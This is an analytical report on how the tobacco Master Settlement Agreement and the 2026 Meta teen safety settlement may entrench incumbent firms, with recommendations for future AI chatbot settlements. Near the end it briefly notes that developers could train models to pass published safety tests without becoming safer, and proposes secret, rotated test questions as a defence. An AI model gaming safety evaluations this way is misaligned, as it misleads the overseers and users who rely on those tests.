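Outside firms had 8.4 percent of the market in 2003, when the first states repealed the escrow loophole. Most states had repealed it by the end of 2004. The outside firms' share fell to 6.1 percent in 2005 and 5.7 percent in 2007, then stayed between about 6 and 7 percent until 2017. This is roughly what one would expect if the loophole had been driving their growth.

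How much market share the outside firms lost is uncertain, though. NAAG publishes a second version of its series, which assumes more tobacco in each roll-your-own cigarette. In that version the outside firms' share was only 5.9 percent in 2003 and 6.2 percent in 2004, and fell to 5.4 percent by 2007. The later signatories' share for 2003 is almost 2 percentage points higher in the second version, while the original signatories' share is nearly the same in both. A different conversion rate for loose tobacco can't explain this by itself, so the two versions must also classify some manufacturers differently. Both versions still show that the outside firms' growth stopped for more than a decade.

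States were also introducing their lists of approved brands in the same years as the repeal. Minnesota, Alaska, Michigan and Utah also put fees of 25 to 35 cents a pack on outside firms' cigarettes alone. Unlike escrow deposits, these fees are never refunded. Tennessee's governor vetoed a 30-cent fee in 2005 that RJR had strongly supported. The states' measures together probably stopped the outside firms' expansion, but nobody has shown how much of this was due to closing the loophole.

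The halt did not last, and the original signatories lost 7.6 percentage points of market share between 2017 and 2022, while other signatories and outside firms both gained. NAAG calculated that signatories had lost enough share to outside firms by 2021 to reduce that year's payments to the states by up to $1.7 billion. The economic studies end long before this second decline, so they can't explain it, but it shows that small cigarette companies could still grow more than twenty years after the settlement. In February 2026, the South Dakota Department of Revenue's *Certified Tobacco Brands* (2026) still listed six outside manufacturers, including Cheyenne International and Dosal Tobacco.

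### Concentration and the 2004 merger

Viscusi and Hersch used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index to check whether the market had become more concentrated. The index was 3,327 in 1998, 3,222 in 2003 and 3,336 in 2005. Philip Morris had 49 percent of the market in both 1998 and 2005. They concluded that the effects on concentration were modest and that there was no evidence of an anticompetitive increase.

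The index would have fallen further if RJR and Brown and Williamson had not merged in 2004. Viscusi and Hersch removed the merger's effect by treating the two companies as one firm throughout. Calculated this way, the index fell from 4,066 in 1997 to 3,336 in 2005, which they call a substantial decrease.

The trade estimates they used for the years in between probably missed many small firms until 2004, which would make the market look more concentrated before the merger than it was. The estimates give "others", meaning the smallest firms, 2.5 percent of the market in 2003 and 9.7 percent in 2004, but NAAG's data show no such jump.

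The market shares in Tauras and colleagues' study give a clearer picture because they account more fully for small firms. Those shares put the index at about 3,230 in 1997 and between 2,660 and 2,860 in 2003, depending on whether the remaining firms are treated as very many or as one. The merger then added about 390 points, which reversed at least two-thirds of the decline.

Viscusi and Hersch's yearly figures therefore understate the case that competition from small firms reduced concentration and that the merger reversed most of that reduction. It is unknown whether the MSA contributed to the merger. Losing customers to cheap brands gave both companies a motive to combine, but none of these studies tests whether they would have done so anyway.

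### Advertising money became discounts

Total marketing expenditure rose from $8.0 billion in 1998 to $13.0 billion in 2005, measured in 2005 dollars, despite the MSA's advertising restrictions. Some economists had expected those restrictions to protect established brands, since companies would have no way to introduce new ones.

Critics of the MSA have often cited that increase as proof that its advertising restrictions didn't work. Viscusi and Hersch show that the total is misleading, because the Federal Trade Commission counts price cuts paid for through retailers as marketing. Discounts, coupons and offers such as a free second pack made up 76 percent of the total in 1998 and 93 percent in 2005. Other marketing spending fell by about three-fifths, from $1.9 billion to under $0.8 billion. Spending on outdoor advertising fell from $353 million to $10 million.

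Some of the decline in advertising would have happened without the MSA. Magazine advertising was already falling, and Viscusi and Hersch found no statistically significant further drop after the MSA. Sloan and colleagues, whose advertising data end in 2001, found that marketing spending, excluding coupons and promotions, stayed close to its earlier downward trend. The clearest effects were on the kinds of advertising the MSA restricted directly, such as billboards and branded merchandise.

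The discounts continued, and in 2019 they came to $7.1 billion, or 93 percent of the industry's marketing spending, according to *Trends in Overall and Menthol Market Shares of Leading Cigarette Brands*. They also qualify the idea of a price umbrella, because a company can offer discounts in towns where cheap brands are selling well and keep its full price elsewhere. This lets it compete with small firms locally without cutting prices for all its customers, which is harder for a newcomer to survive than a high price everywhere.

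On the evidence so far, the advertising restrictions did not stop small firms from growing, but they may have prevented a newcomer from building a premium brand. Both the small signatories and the outside firms sold mainly discount cigarettes, and none came to rival Marlboro.

### Did the companies stop competing with each other?

Ciliberto and Kuminoff made the most direct attempt to find out whether the large companies were colluding. They used sales records from five supermarkets in Knoxville, Tennessee, covering 291 kinds of packs and cartons from late 1993 to 2002.

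They first estimated how smokers respond to prices, allowing for addiction and for whether smokers expected prices to rise. Before the settlements, a 1 percent increase in the price of a typical pack reduced its sales by about 0.9 percent. A company can earn more by raising its price when sales fall by a smaller percentage than the price rises, so the companies were charging less than would have maximized their short-term profits. That fits the price war that Philip Morris had started in 1993. After the settlements, the same increase reduced sales by about 1.35 percent, which is closer to what one would expect from companies setting prices to maximize profit.

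Next, the researchers needed the cost of making and selling a pack. The companies don't publish this, so the researchers assumed that it equalled the lowest price charged for each pack during the price war, from 1994 to 1996. They then used costs and demand to calculate the prices the companies would have set under different kinds of behavior. The companies might compete or act as one, and they might consider only current profits, look one quarter ahead, or take all future profits into account.

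The table gives their results for 2002, when the actual median price was $2.66. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Behavior | Cost assumption | Predicted price | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing, current profits only | Price-war prices | $3.55 | $3.17–$4.22 |
| Competing, all future profits | Price-war prices | $3.19 | $3.03–$3.28 |
| Colluding, all future profits | Price-war prices | $2.67 | $1.95–$3.42 |
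| Competing, all future profits | Accounting costs | $2.67 | $2.25–$2.86 |

A model in which cigarette companies collude and take future sales into account predicts the actual price almost exactly. Surprisingly, assuming that they compete leads to predicted prices that are too high. Because smoking is addictive, a low price today creates smokers who will buy tomorrow. A competing company has to share those future customers with its rivals, but companies acting together would keep all of them, so they have more reason to hold today's price down.

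The last row shows that the finding is sensitive to the cost estimates. When Ciliberto and Kuminoff replaced their estimates with figures from the companies' accounts, which were a little over half as large, ordinary competition fitted the 2002 price just as well. They think their first estimates are closer to the truth, because it would be strange for companies to charge so far above cost during a price war. If true costs lie between the two sets of figures, they say, the companies' behavior lies between ordinary competition and what the first estimates implied.

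The range for collusion is also too wide to provide a strong test. It runs from $1.95 to $3.42 and contains the entire range for competition, so almost any plausible price would have been consistent with collusion. Failing to reject collusion is therefore much weaker evidence than detecting it would be. Before 2000, even this model predicted prices well above the real ones.

The study also assumes that small manufacturers had no effect on the large companies' pricing, which leaves out the firms that matter most for entrenchment. It does support the view that the large companies changed their behavior. The price war ended at about the time they began to settle, and prices afterwards were consistent with companies that thought about the long term. Ciliberto and Kuminoff acknowledge that data from one city cannot show whether the settlements ended the price war or the companies had simply tired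 of it.

### Other things that changed the market

State tax increases can't explain why the companies' own prices rose so much. Their increase of more than a dollar by 2002 excludes these taxes, which also apply to outside firms' cigarettes. Viscusi and Hersch report that only five states left their cigarette taxes unchanged between 1998 and 2008. Twenty raised them by a dollar or more a pack, and New York added $2.19.

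The tax increases were also partly linked to the litigation. *Litigation and the Political Clout of the Tobacco Companies*, which used state beer taxes as a comparison, found that state cigarette taxes were about 10 cents higher after the MSA. It attributes this to the lawsuits weakening the industry politically. It attributes the rise in prices to the settlement's payment structure and the small number of companies in the market.

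Americans had been smoking less for decades, and after 1998 the decline was partly a result of the settlements. *The impact of the master settlement agreement on cigarette consumption* (Sloan and Trogdon, 2004) used a national sample from 1990 to 2002 and found that the settlements affected smoking mainly by raising prices. Many new firms entered even though the market was shrinking, which suggests how attractive the large companies' prices had made it.

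From 2009 the MSA's effect becomes much harder to isolate. A federal tax increase added 61.6 cents a pack that year. The new federal tobacco law restricted marketing further and required the FDA to review new cigarettes before companies could sell them, but it exempted products already on sale in February 2007. The review is therefore a barrier to entry that older brands don't face. If no new cigarette company appeared after 2009, the federal law would be at least as likely a cause as the MSA.

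The outside firms' combined share did not change dramatically after the law passed. It was 6.5 percent in 2009, 6.6 percent in 2010 and 5.9 percent in 2011. But a combined share does not show whether sales came from new companies or from older outside firms selling more of their existing brands, so the outside firms' later growth could have occurred with hardly any new companies entering the market.

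### The argument over a cartel

The Cato Institute made the critics' case early, when outside firms reportedly had almost 4 percent of the market. It said the MSA had "cartelized" the industry. Small firms could sell a pack for as little as $1 while the big brands cost more than $3, and starting a cigarette company takes little capital. Cato reasoned that four companies would not still have 96 percent of the market unless something was keeping the others out. It attributed the small firms' gains to gaps in the barrier. For instance, four states had no escrow requirement at that time, and some distributors carried cigarettes from those states into others.

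The small firms' growth doesn't refute this argument, because a cartel can lose market share and still profit from its high prices. Outside firms also stopped growing once states had tightened their laws, as Cato's account of the leaks would predict.

But smokers' brand loyalty can explain much of the 96 percent without any barrier, and small firms had struggled to grow long before 1998. The four companies' share then fell much further than a barrier with "a few leaks" would suggest. The MSA did not block new competitors, but the escrow statutes probably slowed them down, since even a partial deposit raised their costs and stricter enforcement coincided with the end of their growth.

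The evidence that the large companies raised prices together is strong, but it doesn't prove they formed a cartel, because companies in a concentrated market can do this by watching each other, without any agreement on prices. The evidence that the MSA made them coordinate more closely is suggestive at best and depends on a guess about what cigarettes cost to make.

No study supports the broadest claim, that the MSA left the original signatories stronger than they would have been without a settlement. Testing it would require an estimate of what the market would have looked like if the states had gone to trial. Sloan and colleagues compare tobacco with other industries, Viscusi and Hersch compare the market with its own past, and Ciliberto and Kuminoff compare prices with a model's predictions. None of them estimates what the companies might have lost in court.

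## Setting conduct rules and asking rivals to match them

Besides payments, a settlement can impose conduct terms, which are rules on how a firm must design, test, market or audit its products. These terms can cost a small company more than any payment, but they don't appear in the headline total. They favor large firms in two main ways. Limits on marketing protect brands that people already know, and duties with a fixed cost are more expensive per user for a firm with fewer users.

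### Limits on marketing

Besides billboards and cartoons, the MSA banned advertisements on public transport and most branded merchandise. It allowed each company one brand-name sponsorship a year, and free samples only in places closed to minors. Marlboro already had decades of advertising behind it, but a brand launched in 1999 had to become known without several of the usual methods. The limits applied only to signatories, so a company that hadn't signed could still rent a billboard. But a company selling the cheapest pack in the shop had little profit to spend on building an image, so this freedom was of little use to it.

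Bulow and Klemperer thought that marketing limits could raise or lower the cigarette companies' profits. Limits raise profits if advertising mainly moves smokers from one brand to another. Suppose two companies split the market equally and each spends $100 million a year on advertising. If both stop, each keeps its half and saves $100 million a year. Neither would stop alone, and a private agreement to stop together could break antitrust law, but a settlement can stop them both.

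Limits on advertising lower profits if advertising brings in new smokers or makes people willing to pay more for a familiar brand. Companies that can't advertise may also compete on price, much as the cigarette companies shifted money from advertising to discounts.

A limit can entrench the signatories even if it lowers their profits. If it pushes companies to compete on price, newcomers may do well among the cheapest products but never build a brand they can charge more for, as may have happened with cigarettes.

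### Fixed costs and small firms

Suppose a duty costs a firm F dollars a year, regardless of how many users it has. A firm with q users then pays F/q per user. Like a lump sum, this cost gives established firms no immediate reason to raise prices, but a newcomer has to pay it every year it stays in business.

The cost determines how large a firm must be to survive. If a firm earns m dollars per user before fixed costs and already has fixed costs of K, it breaks even when

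q = (K + F)/m

In a hypothetical case where m is $4 a year and K is $8 million, a firm needs 2 million users to break even. A duty that costs $12 million a year raises that to 5 million. A firm with 3 million users would go from making $4 million a year to losing $8 million. A firm with 100 million users would see its profit fall from $392 million to $380 million, or about 3 percent. If the small firm closes, the large one may recover the $12 million from its customers.

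Many conduct terms have other kinds of cost. Muting notifications during school hours takes some programming, and the company also loses whatever the missed visits were worth. A limit on teenagers' time costs a company in proportion to how much it depends on them, so it could hurt a small platform used mostly by teenagers far more than YouTube. A drafter has to sort the duties by how their costs vary between companies, and the Meta settlement contains several kinds.

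### What Meta agreed to do

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, went on trial in Oakland, California, on August 18, 2026. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey accused it of misleading the public about the risks of social media to adolescents. About two dozen other states accused it of collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent, according to Daily Journal. That claim rested on the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). Meta denied the allegations, and the parties settled on August 26.

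Mealey's *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (2026) reports that the settlement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. That makes 51 attorneys general. Some accounts give the total as 52 because they include Texas, which made its own deal with Meta.

Sources also disagree about when the court approved the deal. According to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release*, the court docket shows that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers entered the consent judgment on August 26, without waiting for the September response dates first listed. Earlier that day, the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) had described the deal as still subject to approval.

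Meta limits teenagers to two hours a day, according to the PPC Land headline *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*. Meta (2026) describes time limits that teenagers can't turn off, default blocks at night and muted notifications during school hours. The Texas deal has similar terms. Its night setting runs from midnight to 6 a.m. and its school setting from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m., and a parent can lift the two-hour limit.

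The settlement also requires Meta to hide like counts from teenagers by default, remove certain filters that imitate cosmetic procedures, and offer a non-personalized feed, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). The personalized feed remains the default, and the settlement does not address infinite scroll.

Limits for teenagers only work if Meta knows which users are teenagers, so the settlement requires age assurance, meaning any method of estimating or checking a user's age. It also sets maximum error rates, measured as the share of teenagers whom a method misclassifies as adults, excluding cases in which a user deliberately got around the check.

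| Method | Deadline | Ages 13 to 15 (percent) | Ages 16 and 17 (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought from an outside vendor | Within one year | 3 | 10 |
| Built by Meta | Year one | 7 | 14 |
| Built by Meta | Year two | 5 | 10 |

An accredited tester must check each method every year. If Meta uses a certified commercial method as the vendor intended, the settlement presumes that it has complied. Meta gets no such presumption for its own methods, which it must supervise continuously.

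Testing is an example of a fixed cost. If a method's true error rate for 13- to 15-year-olds is 2 percent, a tester needs a sample of about 530 people in that age group, with known ages, to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 3 percent. This assumes the error rate in the sample is also 2 percent. The required sample size is the same for a platform with 1 million users as for one with 100 million.

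Meta must also try to build a model that detects children under 13, with a prototype due within a year. Training it may require data about children, which COPPA restricts. The 51 attorneys general therefore released Meta from COPPA and similar state claims over data it keeps solely to find and remove these children. Meta's duty to build the prototype depends on that release. The Federal Trade Commission, which also enforces COPPA, did not sign it.

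ComplexDiscovery notes that other companies can't assume they would get the same protection. States could still sue a start-up that trained the same kind of model on the same kind of data. This difference may give Meta a more lasting advantage than anything in the payment terms. The states could easily remove it by promising the same treatment to any company that accepts the same limits on the data.

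An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and internal documents, and will report to a committee of up to six attorney general offices. Meta must write a plan to correct any material weakness the auditor finds, but it doesn't have to follow the auditor's other recommendations. The states apparently have to keep the reports confidential. Critics object that parents won't see them. Competitors won't see them either, so a newcomer can't learn from them which of Meta's measures worked and may have to pay to find out for itself.

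Most of the obligations last ten years. The auditor's work ends sooner, 120 days after its fifth final report.

### How much Meta will pay

Press reports have put the total at $16.7 billion, $17.1 billion and about $18 billion. ComplexDiscovery attributes the difference between the first two figures to $459 million for older claims about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained Facebook users' data. Those claims do not concern teenagers. New Jersey's attorney general gave a minimum of $12.1 billion and a maximum of $17.1 billion.

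Meta describes its $18 billion as $12.7 billion guaranteed and $5.3 billion conditional. These figures fit the others if Meta counted Texas and left out Cambridge Analytica. The table shows the calculation in billions of dollars, and some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Part | Guaranteed | Conditional | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child-safety claims of the 51 attorneys general | 11.6 | 5.0 | 16.7 |
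| Texas | 1.05 | 0.285 | 1.335 |
| Both, as Meta describes them | 12.7 | 5.3 | 18.0 |
| Cambridge Analytica claims | 0.46 | None | 0.46 |

Meta could pay about $18.5 billion in total. The maximum under the multistate deal is $17.1 billion, or $16.7 billion for the child-safety claims alone. New Jersey's attorney general called the multistate deal the largest state consumer protection settlement apart from the tobacco settlements of the 1990s, according to Kerr County Lead's *Federal judge approves Meta settlement sending over $1 billion to Texas*.

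The guaranteed payments don't rise with Meta's users or sales, so they work like a lump sum paid in installments and don't create a cost that a newcomer would have to match. But the conditional $5 billion depends on what Meta's competitors do.

### The matching clause

A matching clause makes part of a settlement depend on named rivals accepting similar duties. Meta's announcement named YouTube and TikTok, but the agreement also names Snap, the company behind Snapchat. The announcement probably left Snap out because the clause has one condition about conduct and another about money, and only the conduct condition involves Snap.

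The conduct condition requires all three companies to adopt a stricter night block and a stricter daily limit (one hour, according to Meta's announcement). They must also accept age-assurance duties for teenagers at least as strict as Meta's and at least five years of independent audits. A rival can adopt these rules through a binding commitment, under a law that requires them, or voluntarily if an independent auditor confirms that it has done so. The rules must cover all of the rival's features except messaging and long videos, unless Meta agrees in writing to another exception. If the condition is met, Meta's own limits tighten too.

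The money condition applies only to named rivals with annual profits above $10 billion, which excludes Snap. Such a rival must owe a state at least as much as Meta's conditional payment to that state. States can meet this condition individually or through a joint settlement.

So Snap would not have to pay anything, but by refusing the stricter limits it could keep the other 51 jurisdictions from collecting about $5 billion. The extra money for Texas depends only on YouTube and TikTok.

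In *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement*, Hendrix (2026) discussed the clause with three specialists the day after the parties announced the settlement. One of them, Alissa Cooper of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy center, thought that a single state could release the $5 billion for everyone by passing a law with the required limits. That seems too optimistic, because such a law might help meet the conduct condition but would not make YouTube or TikTok pay anyone.

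### Rewarding states for binding rivals

Tobacco's market-share adjustment also tied the states' money to the treatment of other companies, but in a different way.

| | Tobacco's market-share adjustment | Meta's matching clause |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | Signatories lose enough market share to outside firms | Rivals accept similar duties, and the most profitable also pay |
| Effect on the states | They can lose money they were due | They gain money beyond the guaranteed payments |
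| Effect on the signatories | They pay less | Meta pays more and accepts stricter limits |
| How a state can protect or increase its payment | Enforce an escrow statute | Sue, settle or legislate |

The Meta clause is milder than the tobacco one. A state that takes no action against TikTok keeps all its guaranteed money, while a state that stopped enforcing its escrow statute could lose a year's tobacco payments. The clause also doesn't reduce what Meta owes if it loses users to competitors. Meta would owe the states the same amount even if half of Instagram's teenagers left for a better product.

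The clause can still distort how states bargain with Meta's rivals. Suppose a state's conditional payment from Meta is $100 million (an invented figure), and everyone except TikTok has met the conditions. TikTok has adopted the limits but offers the state only $90 million. If the state accepts, it gets $90 million and nothing more from Meta. If it holds out and TikTok pays $100 million, Meta's payment comes due too, and the state gets $200 million. The last $10 million from TikTok is therefore worth $110 million to the state. In effect, Meta and the states have negotiated a minimum price for TikTok's settlement without TikTok present, and that minimum applies regardless of the evidence against TikTok.

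### Boxing in rivals or preventing a race to laxer services

The case for asking rivals to match Meta's limits is that teenagers might otherwise switch platforms. Suppose a teenager spends three hours a day on Instagram and one on TikTok. A two-hour limit on Instagram alone might just move an hour to TikTok. Instagram would lose business, and the teenager would spend as long online as before. Meta argues that its limits will be "truly effective" only if TikTok and YouTube adopt them too. That argument could be right, even though Meta has an obvious interest in making it and, as Cooper observed, it is in tension with Meta's denial that its products are compulsive.

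The attorneys general had their own reason for wanting the clause, which could extend the protections to three more companies without the states having to win a case against each. Meetali Jain, a lawyer who directs the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, said in the same discussion that the states thought their strongest case was against Meta, though private plaintiffs had sued all four companies. The Wisconsin Department of Justice called the settlement a "down payment" toward safer social media across the industry.

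A court might not have produced this result. *Weiser announces historic settlement with Meta*, from the Colorado Attorney General's Office, describes the terms as going well beyond what any court was likely to order. Matthew Lawrence, the third specialist in the discussion, says that in New Mexico's separate case a judge found serious harm and awarded a large sum but refused to order structural changes at Meta for fear of disrupting the market. Applying the same limits to Meta's rivals would partly answer that concern.

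Lawrence was nevertheless the clause's sharpest critic. He called the settlement a Trojan horse that an industry uses to try to steer the regulation it expects. In 1994 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, warned that self-regulation can raise barriers to entry and let an industry capture its regulators. It advised using self-regulation only where an agency has enough expertise to check the industry's work. Lawrence doubted that a committee of six attorney general offices would have that expertise.

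He also worried about platforms designed differently from Instagram, such as those for families or local communities. A daily limit is meant for products designed to hold people's attention. If a newcomer earns money from subscriptions and has no reason to keep teenagers scrolling, the limit may add costs without preventing much harm.

The clause may instead mostly inflate the announced total. Cooper thought it unlikely that all three rivals would agree. If the chance were 10 percent, a figure made up for illustration, the conditional $5 billion would have an expected value of $500 million. An official judging the deal should rely on the $12.1 billion and treat the rest as a bonus.

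The conduct condition has a reasonable justification, at least for the large services teenagers are most likely to move to, but the money condition does not. How much TikTok has paid Alabama does not affect whether a teenager leaves Instagram for TikTok at midnight. Avoiding the payment also does not help a rival undercut Meta, because the payment is fixed. States that want TikTok to pay for harm it caused can sue TikTok, and its payment should reflect that harm.

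Meta's power to approve exceptions is even harder to defend. If YouTube wanted to exempt a feature for good reason, Meta, one of its largest competitors, would decide whether the exemption counted. An independent auditor or the states should decide instead.

Rivals that match the original terms also copy any flaws in them. David Greene of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that age assurance forces companies to collect more personal information from users of every age. A breach at a vendor that handled age appeals for Discord, a chat platform, may have exposed about 70,000 users' identity documents. If the whole industry adopts the same checks, people who object to them will have fewer services to switch to.

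### What the named rivals have done

YouTube, TikTok and Snap do not appear to have accepted the terms. In November, the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) still described the full $18 billion as an amount Meta would "potentially" pay, which suggests the conditions had not been met.

When Meta settled, TikTok was already under pressure from the courts. Texas had a trial against it scheduled for the fall, and the Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Announces Historic Settlement with Meta Platforms Inc* (2026) said that Alabama would go to trial against TikTok in September. Both states had been preparing these cases before the settlement, so the clause can't explain why they sued, but it could affect the settlement terms they would accept.

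Refusing makes commercial sense for each rival. If TikTok refuses, it keeps its teenage users' time and its money, while Meta remains under the two-hour limit. Only a lawsuit, a statute or serious damage to its reputation would change that, so a matching clause may achieve very little without outside pressure.

### Platforms that the clause does not name

The settlement does not bind start-ups, because the judgment binds only Meta, although Lawrence said that its requirements would apply to any newcomer. A newcomer can still matter, because the conduct condition covers "qualifying new entrants" as well as the three named companies. Hendrix recalled that an entrant qualifies if it has more than five million users who spend half an hour a day on the service for about four months.

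A platform below the threshold can ignore the clause and might even benefit from it, since teenagers who reach the limit on Instagram may switch to it. But if Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap have all adopted the one-hour limit and a new platform passes five million users without adopting it, the industry no longer meets the condition. Hendrix and Cooper both understood this to mean that the arrangement could end, in which case Meta would be free of its stricter limits just as a new competitor appeared.

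The states would then have reason to act against the newcomer, because they would want to keep the stricter limits in place and perhaps any conditional payments that Meta still owed. The newcomer might have done nothing unlawful, and with only five million users it could have trouble paying for annual age tests and a five-year audit. This is the most plausible way for the clause to entrench Meta, though it has not happened yet and depends on the larger rivals agreeing first.

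If newcomers never had to match the limits, though, teenagers could move to a service that kept growing without any protections. A better rule would keep everyone else's limits in place when one company refuses to match them, and let the states judge that company by the risks of its own product. This would remove Meta's excuse to relax its limits and reduce the pressure on the newcomer.

### Choices for an AI settlement

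The Meta settlement does not cover chatbots, even Meta's own, so the states' suits against OpenAI raise the same questions again. A drafter can reduce the risk of entrenchment by choosing carefully how the duties are written, who helps pay for testing and when the duties end.

Marketing limits should cover false claims and little else. A ban on misleading people about a chatbot's safety doesn't hinder an honest newcomer. Requiring companies to pass an expensive approved audit before calling their chatbots safer than others would be more harmful, because ChatGPT is already famous and better safety may be the strongest reason a newcomer can give people to switch. Newcomers should need evidence for the claim, but they shouldn't have to get it from one expensive source.

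**Outcome standards or prescribed methods.** An outcome standard sets a result, such as a maximum error rate, and lets the company choose how to reach it. A prescribed method specifies what the company must build. Outcome standards generally suit newcomers better because newcomers can look for cheaper methods, but companies can meet a poorly chosen measure in damaging ways. Meta's main error rate counts teenagers mistaken for adults. A company could get that rate to zero by treating everyone as a teenager, so a standard also needs to limit how many adults the company misclassifies.

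Even a sound outcome standard can favor companies with more data. A large developer may be able to estimate a user's age from years of activity, while a start-up without that history has to ask for a face scan or a document, which some people will refuse. The Meta settlement allows more errors on younger teenagers when Meta uses its own methods than when it uses methods it has bought. A drafter who copied that rule would give the looser standard to the firms best able to build their own systems.

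The presumption for certified commercial methods is still worth copying. It lets a small company buy a tested product and know that it has complied. If the vendor charges for each check, part of F also becomes a cost that grows with the company's users. Certified methods should remain optional, because requiring them could make every company dependent on a few vendors.

Definitions should match existing law where possible. New York's age-assurance rules, which take effect in January 2027, use five age bands and measure errors differently from the Meta settlement. A company subject to both may have to run two sets of tests on the same system. Large companies can handle the extra testing more easily, so fifty slightly different state standards could unintentionally create a barrier to entry.

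**Size thresholds.** Even if core child protections apply to every firm, as argued earlier, the proof of compliance can vary with a firm's size. A small company could run a standard test and publish the result, while a large one pays for a full audit. The largest developers would give up little by agreeing to an audit, because they have already promised outside audits under the White House Accord. Like payments, the audit duty should grow in steps, so that no company faces a sudden large bill for gaining one more user.

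Small companies can also be dangerous. A companion chatbot with 200,000 users, most of them children, may need more scrutiny than a coding assistant with 20 million. A threshold could therefore be based on the number of minors using a product, or their hours of conversation with it, but only if the state can check those numbers without spending much.

**Shared testing tools.** A settlement could require the signatories to fund tests that any developer may use, such as a large set of conversations that check how a chatbot responds to a suicidal user. Designing such a test costs roughly the same whether one company uses it or a hundred, so sharing it would reduce the fixed cost (F) that a small developer has to spread over little output (q). The public could also compare products on the same measure.

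Developers could train their models to pass a published test without making them safer, so an independent laboratory would need to keep some questions secret and replace them regularly. OpenAI and other signatories could pay for the laboratory but should not run it, because they would be writing the tests for their competitors. The auditor's general findings about which safeguards work should be public too, with trade secrets and personal data removed.

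**Expiry dates.** Ten years is a long time to hold a chatbot's developer to rules written for the products of 2026. A technical duty in an AI settlement could expire after two or three years unless the states show that it still prevents harm. Broader promises, such as not deceiving users, could last longer. However, a company may delay expensive changes if it expects a duty to expire soon.

Meta's auditor will probably finish in early 2032 if its reports are annual. A rival that accepted the matching terms in 2029 would need at least five years of audits, until 2034, and would pay for an auditor for about two years after Meta had stopped. In an AI settlement, any duty a rival takes on to match OpenAI's should also end no later than OpenAI's own.

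## Limiting the government's financial interest in the signatories

A settlement can keep affecting competition long after the companies sign it, because the states that enforce its rules may come to depend on the signatories' money. Haile (2011), in *Sin Taxes*, argues that the MSA put the states on the same side as the cigarette companies they had sued. He worries mostly that states will be too lenient on smoking. The record gives more support to the worry that states will favor the signatories over their competitors and over the people suing them.

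### Payments that depend on the signatories' sales

MSA payments fall along with the original signatories' shipments. Haile gives the formula:

Reduction = 0.98 × base payment × (1 − this year's shipments ÷ 1997 shipments)

If shipments are 1 percent below the 1997 level and the base payment is $8 billion, the states lose about $78 million, whether the missing customers quit smoking or switched to an outside firm. Escrow deposits on the outside firm's cigarettes don't make up the loss, because the firm still owns that money. The market-share adjustment can further reduce the payments to the states.

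An ordinary cigarette tax doesn't create this preference. A state collects the same tax on a pack of Marlboro as on a newcomer's pack, so it loses money if people smoke less but not if they change brands.

The payments soon became part of state budgets. In 2008 the states received $8.2 billion from the settlement, on top of $15.6 billion in cigarette taxes. Settlement money was a small share of state revenue, below 1 percent in 2003 in every state except Mississippi, which had its own settlement, according to Viscusi and Hersch's figures. But even a small sum is hard to replace at short notice. In spring 2003 Ohio expected $126 million from Philip Morris and planned to put about $82 million of it toward that year's deficit, according to SSTI, a group that promotes technology-based economic development.

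### Selling the future payments

Some states securitized their tobacco settlement payments, meaning they sold the right to future payments for cash up front. A state typically sets up a separate corporation to buy that right. The corporation funds the purchase by selling bonds to investors, then repays the investors as the tobacco payments arrive.

GAO's *Tobacco Settlement* (2007), a report to the Senate by Congress's auditors, found that the 46 settling states took in $52.6 billion in fiscal years 2000 to 2005. Fifteen states raised about $16 billion of that through bonds. New York raised the most ($4.2 billion), followed by New Jersey ($2.8 billion) and California ($2.5 billion). SSTI's *Tobacco Settlement* reports that by fiscal year 2005, 24 percent of the states' settlement money went to repaying such bonds.

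Critics objected to the price. Pew Charitable Trusts' *State Tobacco Payout May Be Smaller Than Expected* (1999) reported estimates that Louisiana could sell its $4.6 billion share for between $2 billion and $2.7 billion. The discount is less severe than it looks, because money due in 25 years is worth much less than cash today. If the $4.6 billion came in equal yearly installments over 25 years, selling at those prices would be equivalent to borrowing at about 4.5 to 8 percent interest.

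In return, the investors took the risk that Americans would smoke less than forecast when the bonds were issued. ProPublica's *How Wall Street Tobacco Deals Left States With Billions in Toxic Debt* found that cigarette sales were falling by 3 to 3.5 percent a year, nearly double the rate the deals assumed. Over 25 years, sales that fall 3.25 percent a year drop to 44 percent of their starting level, compared with 60 percent if they fall 2 percent a year.

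Haile recommends selling the payments for this reason. If the bonds let investors collect only from the tobacco money, a state that has sold its share no longer loses money when smoking falls, so it can fight smoking freely. The argument is sound as long as investors accept those terms, but they stopped accepting them in 2003.

### The *Price* verdict

In March 2003 Judge Nicholas Byron of Madison County, Illinois, ruled in *Price v. Philip Morris* that the company had misled smokers about "light" cigarettes. He awarded them $10.2 billion, including $3.1 billion in punitive damages. To stop the smokers from collecting while it appealed, Philip Morris had to post an appeal bond, which guarantees payment if the appeal fails. Byron set the bond at $12 billion.

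Philip Morris then wrote to the state attorneys general that it might not be able to make its next settlement payment, about $2.6 billion due on April 15. Critics didn't believe it. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Philip Morris Threatens to Cut Off State Settlement Payments* (2003) called the letter an attempt to get special protection in court. Los Angeles Times' *Philip Morris May Not Have to Post a $12-Billion Bond* reported that Jeffrey Harris, an economist who testified for the smokers, told Byron the company could raise its prices to pay for the bond. But Wall Street analysts supported the company's account, as Governing's *The Drag On Tobacco Bonds* reported, and investors acted on it.

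Viscusi and Hersch report that the price of tobacco bonds fell by 20 percent. Virginia canceled a $767 million sale, and California also canceled one. New York went ahead with its $4.2 billion sale only after promising to cover any shortfall from general revenue. According to Haile, New York's bonds and some that California issued in 2003 committed the governor to ask the legislature for the money if the tobacco payments fell short. These commitments shifted part of the risk from investors back to the states.

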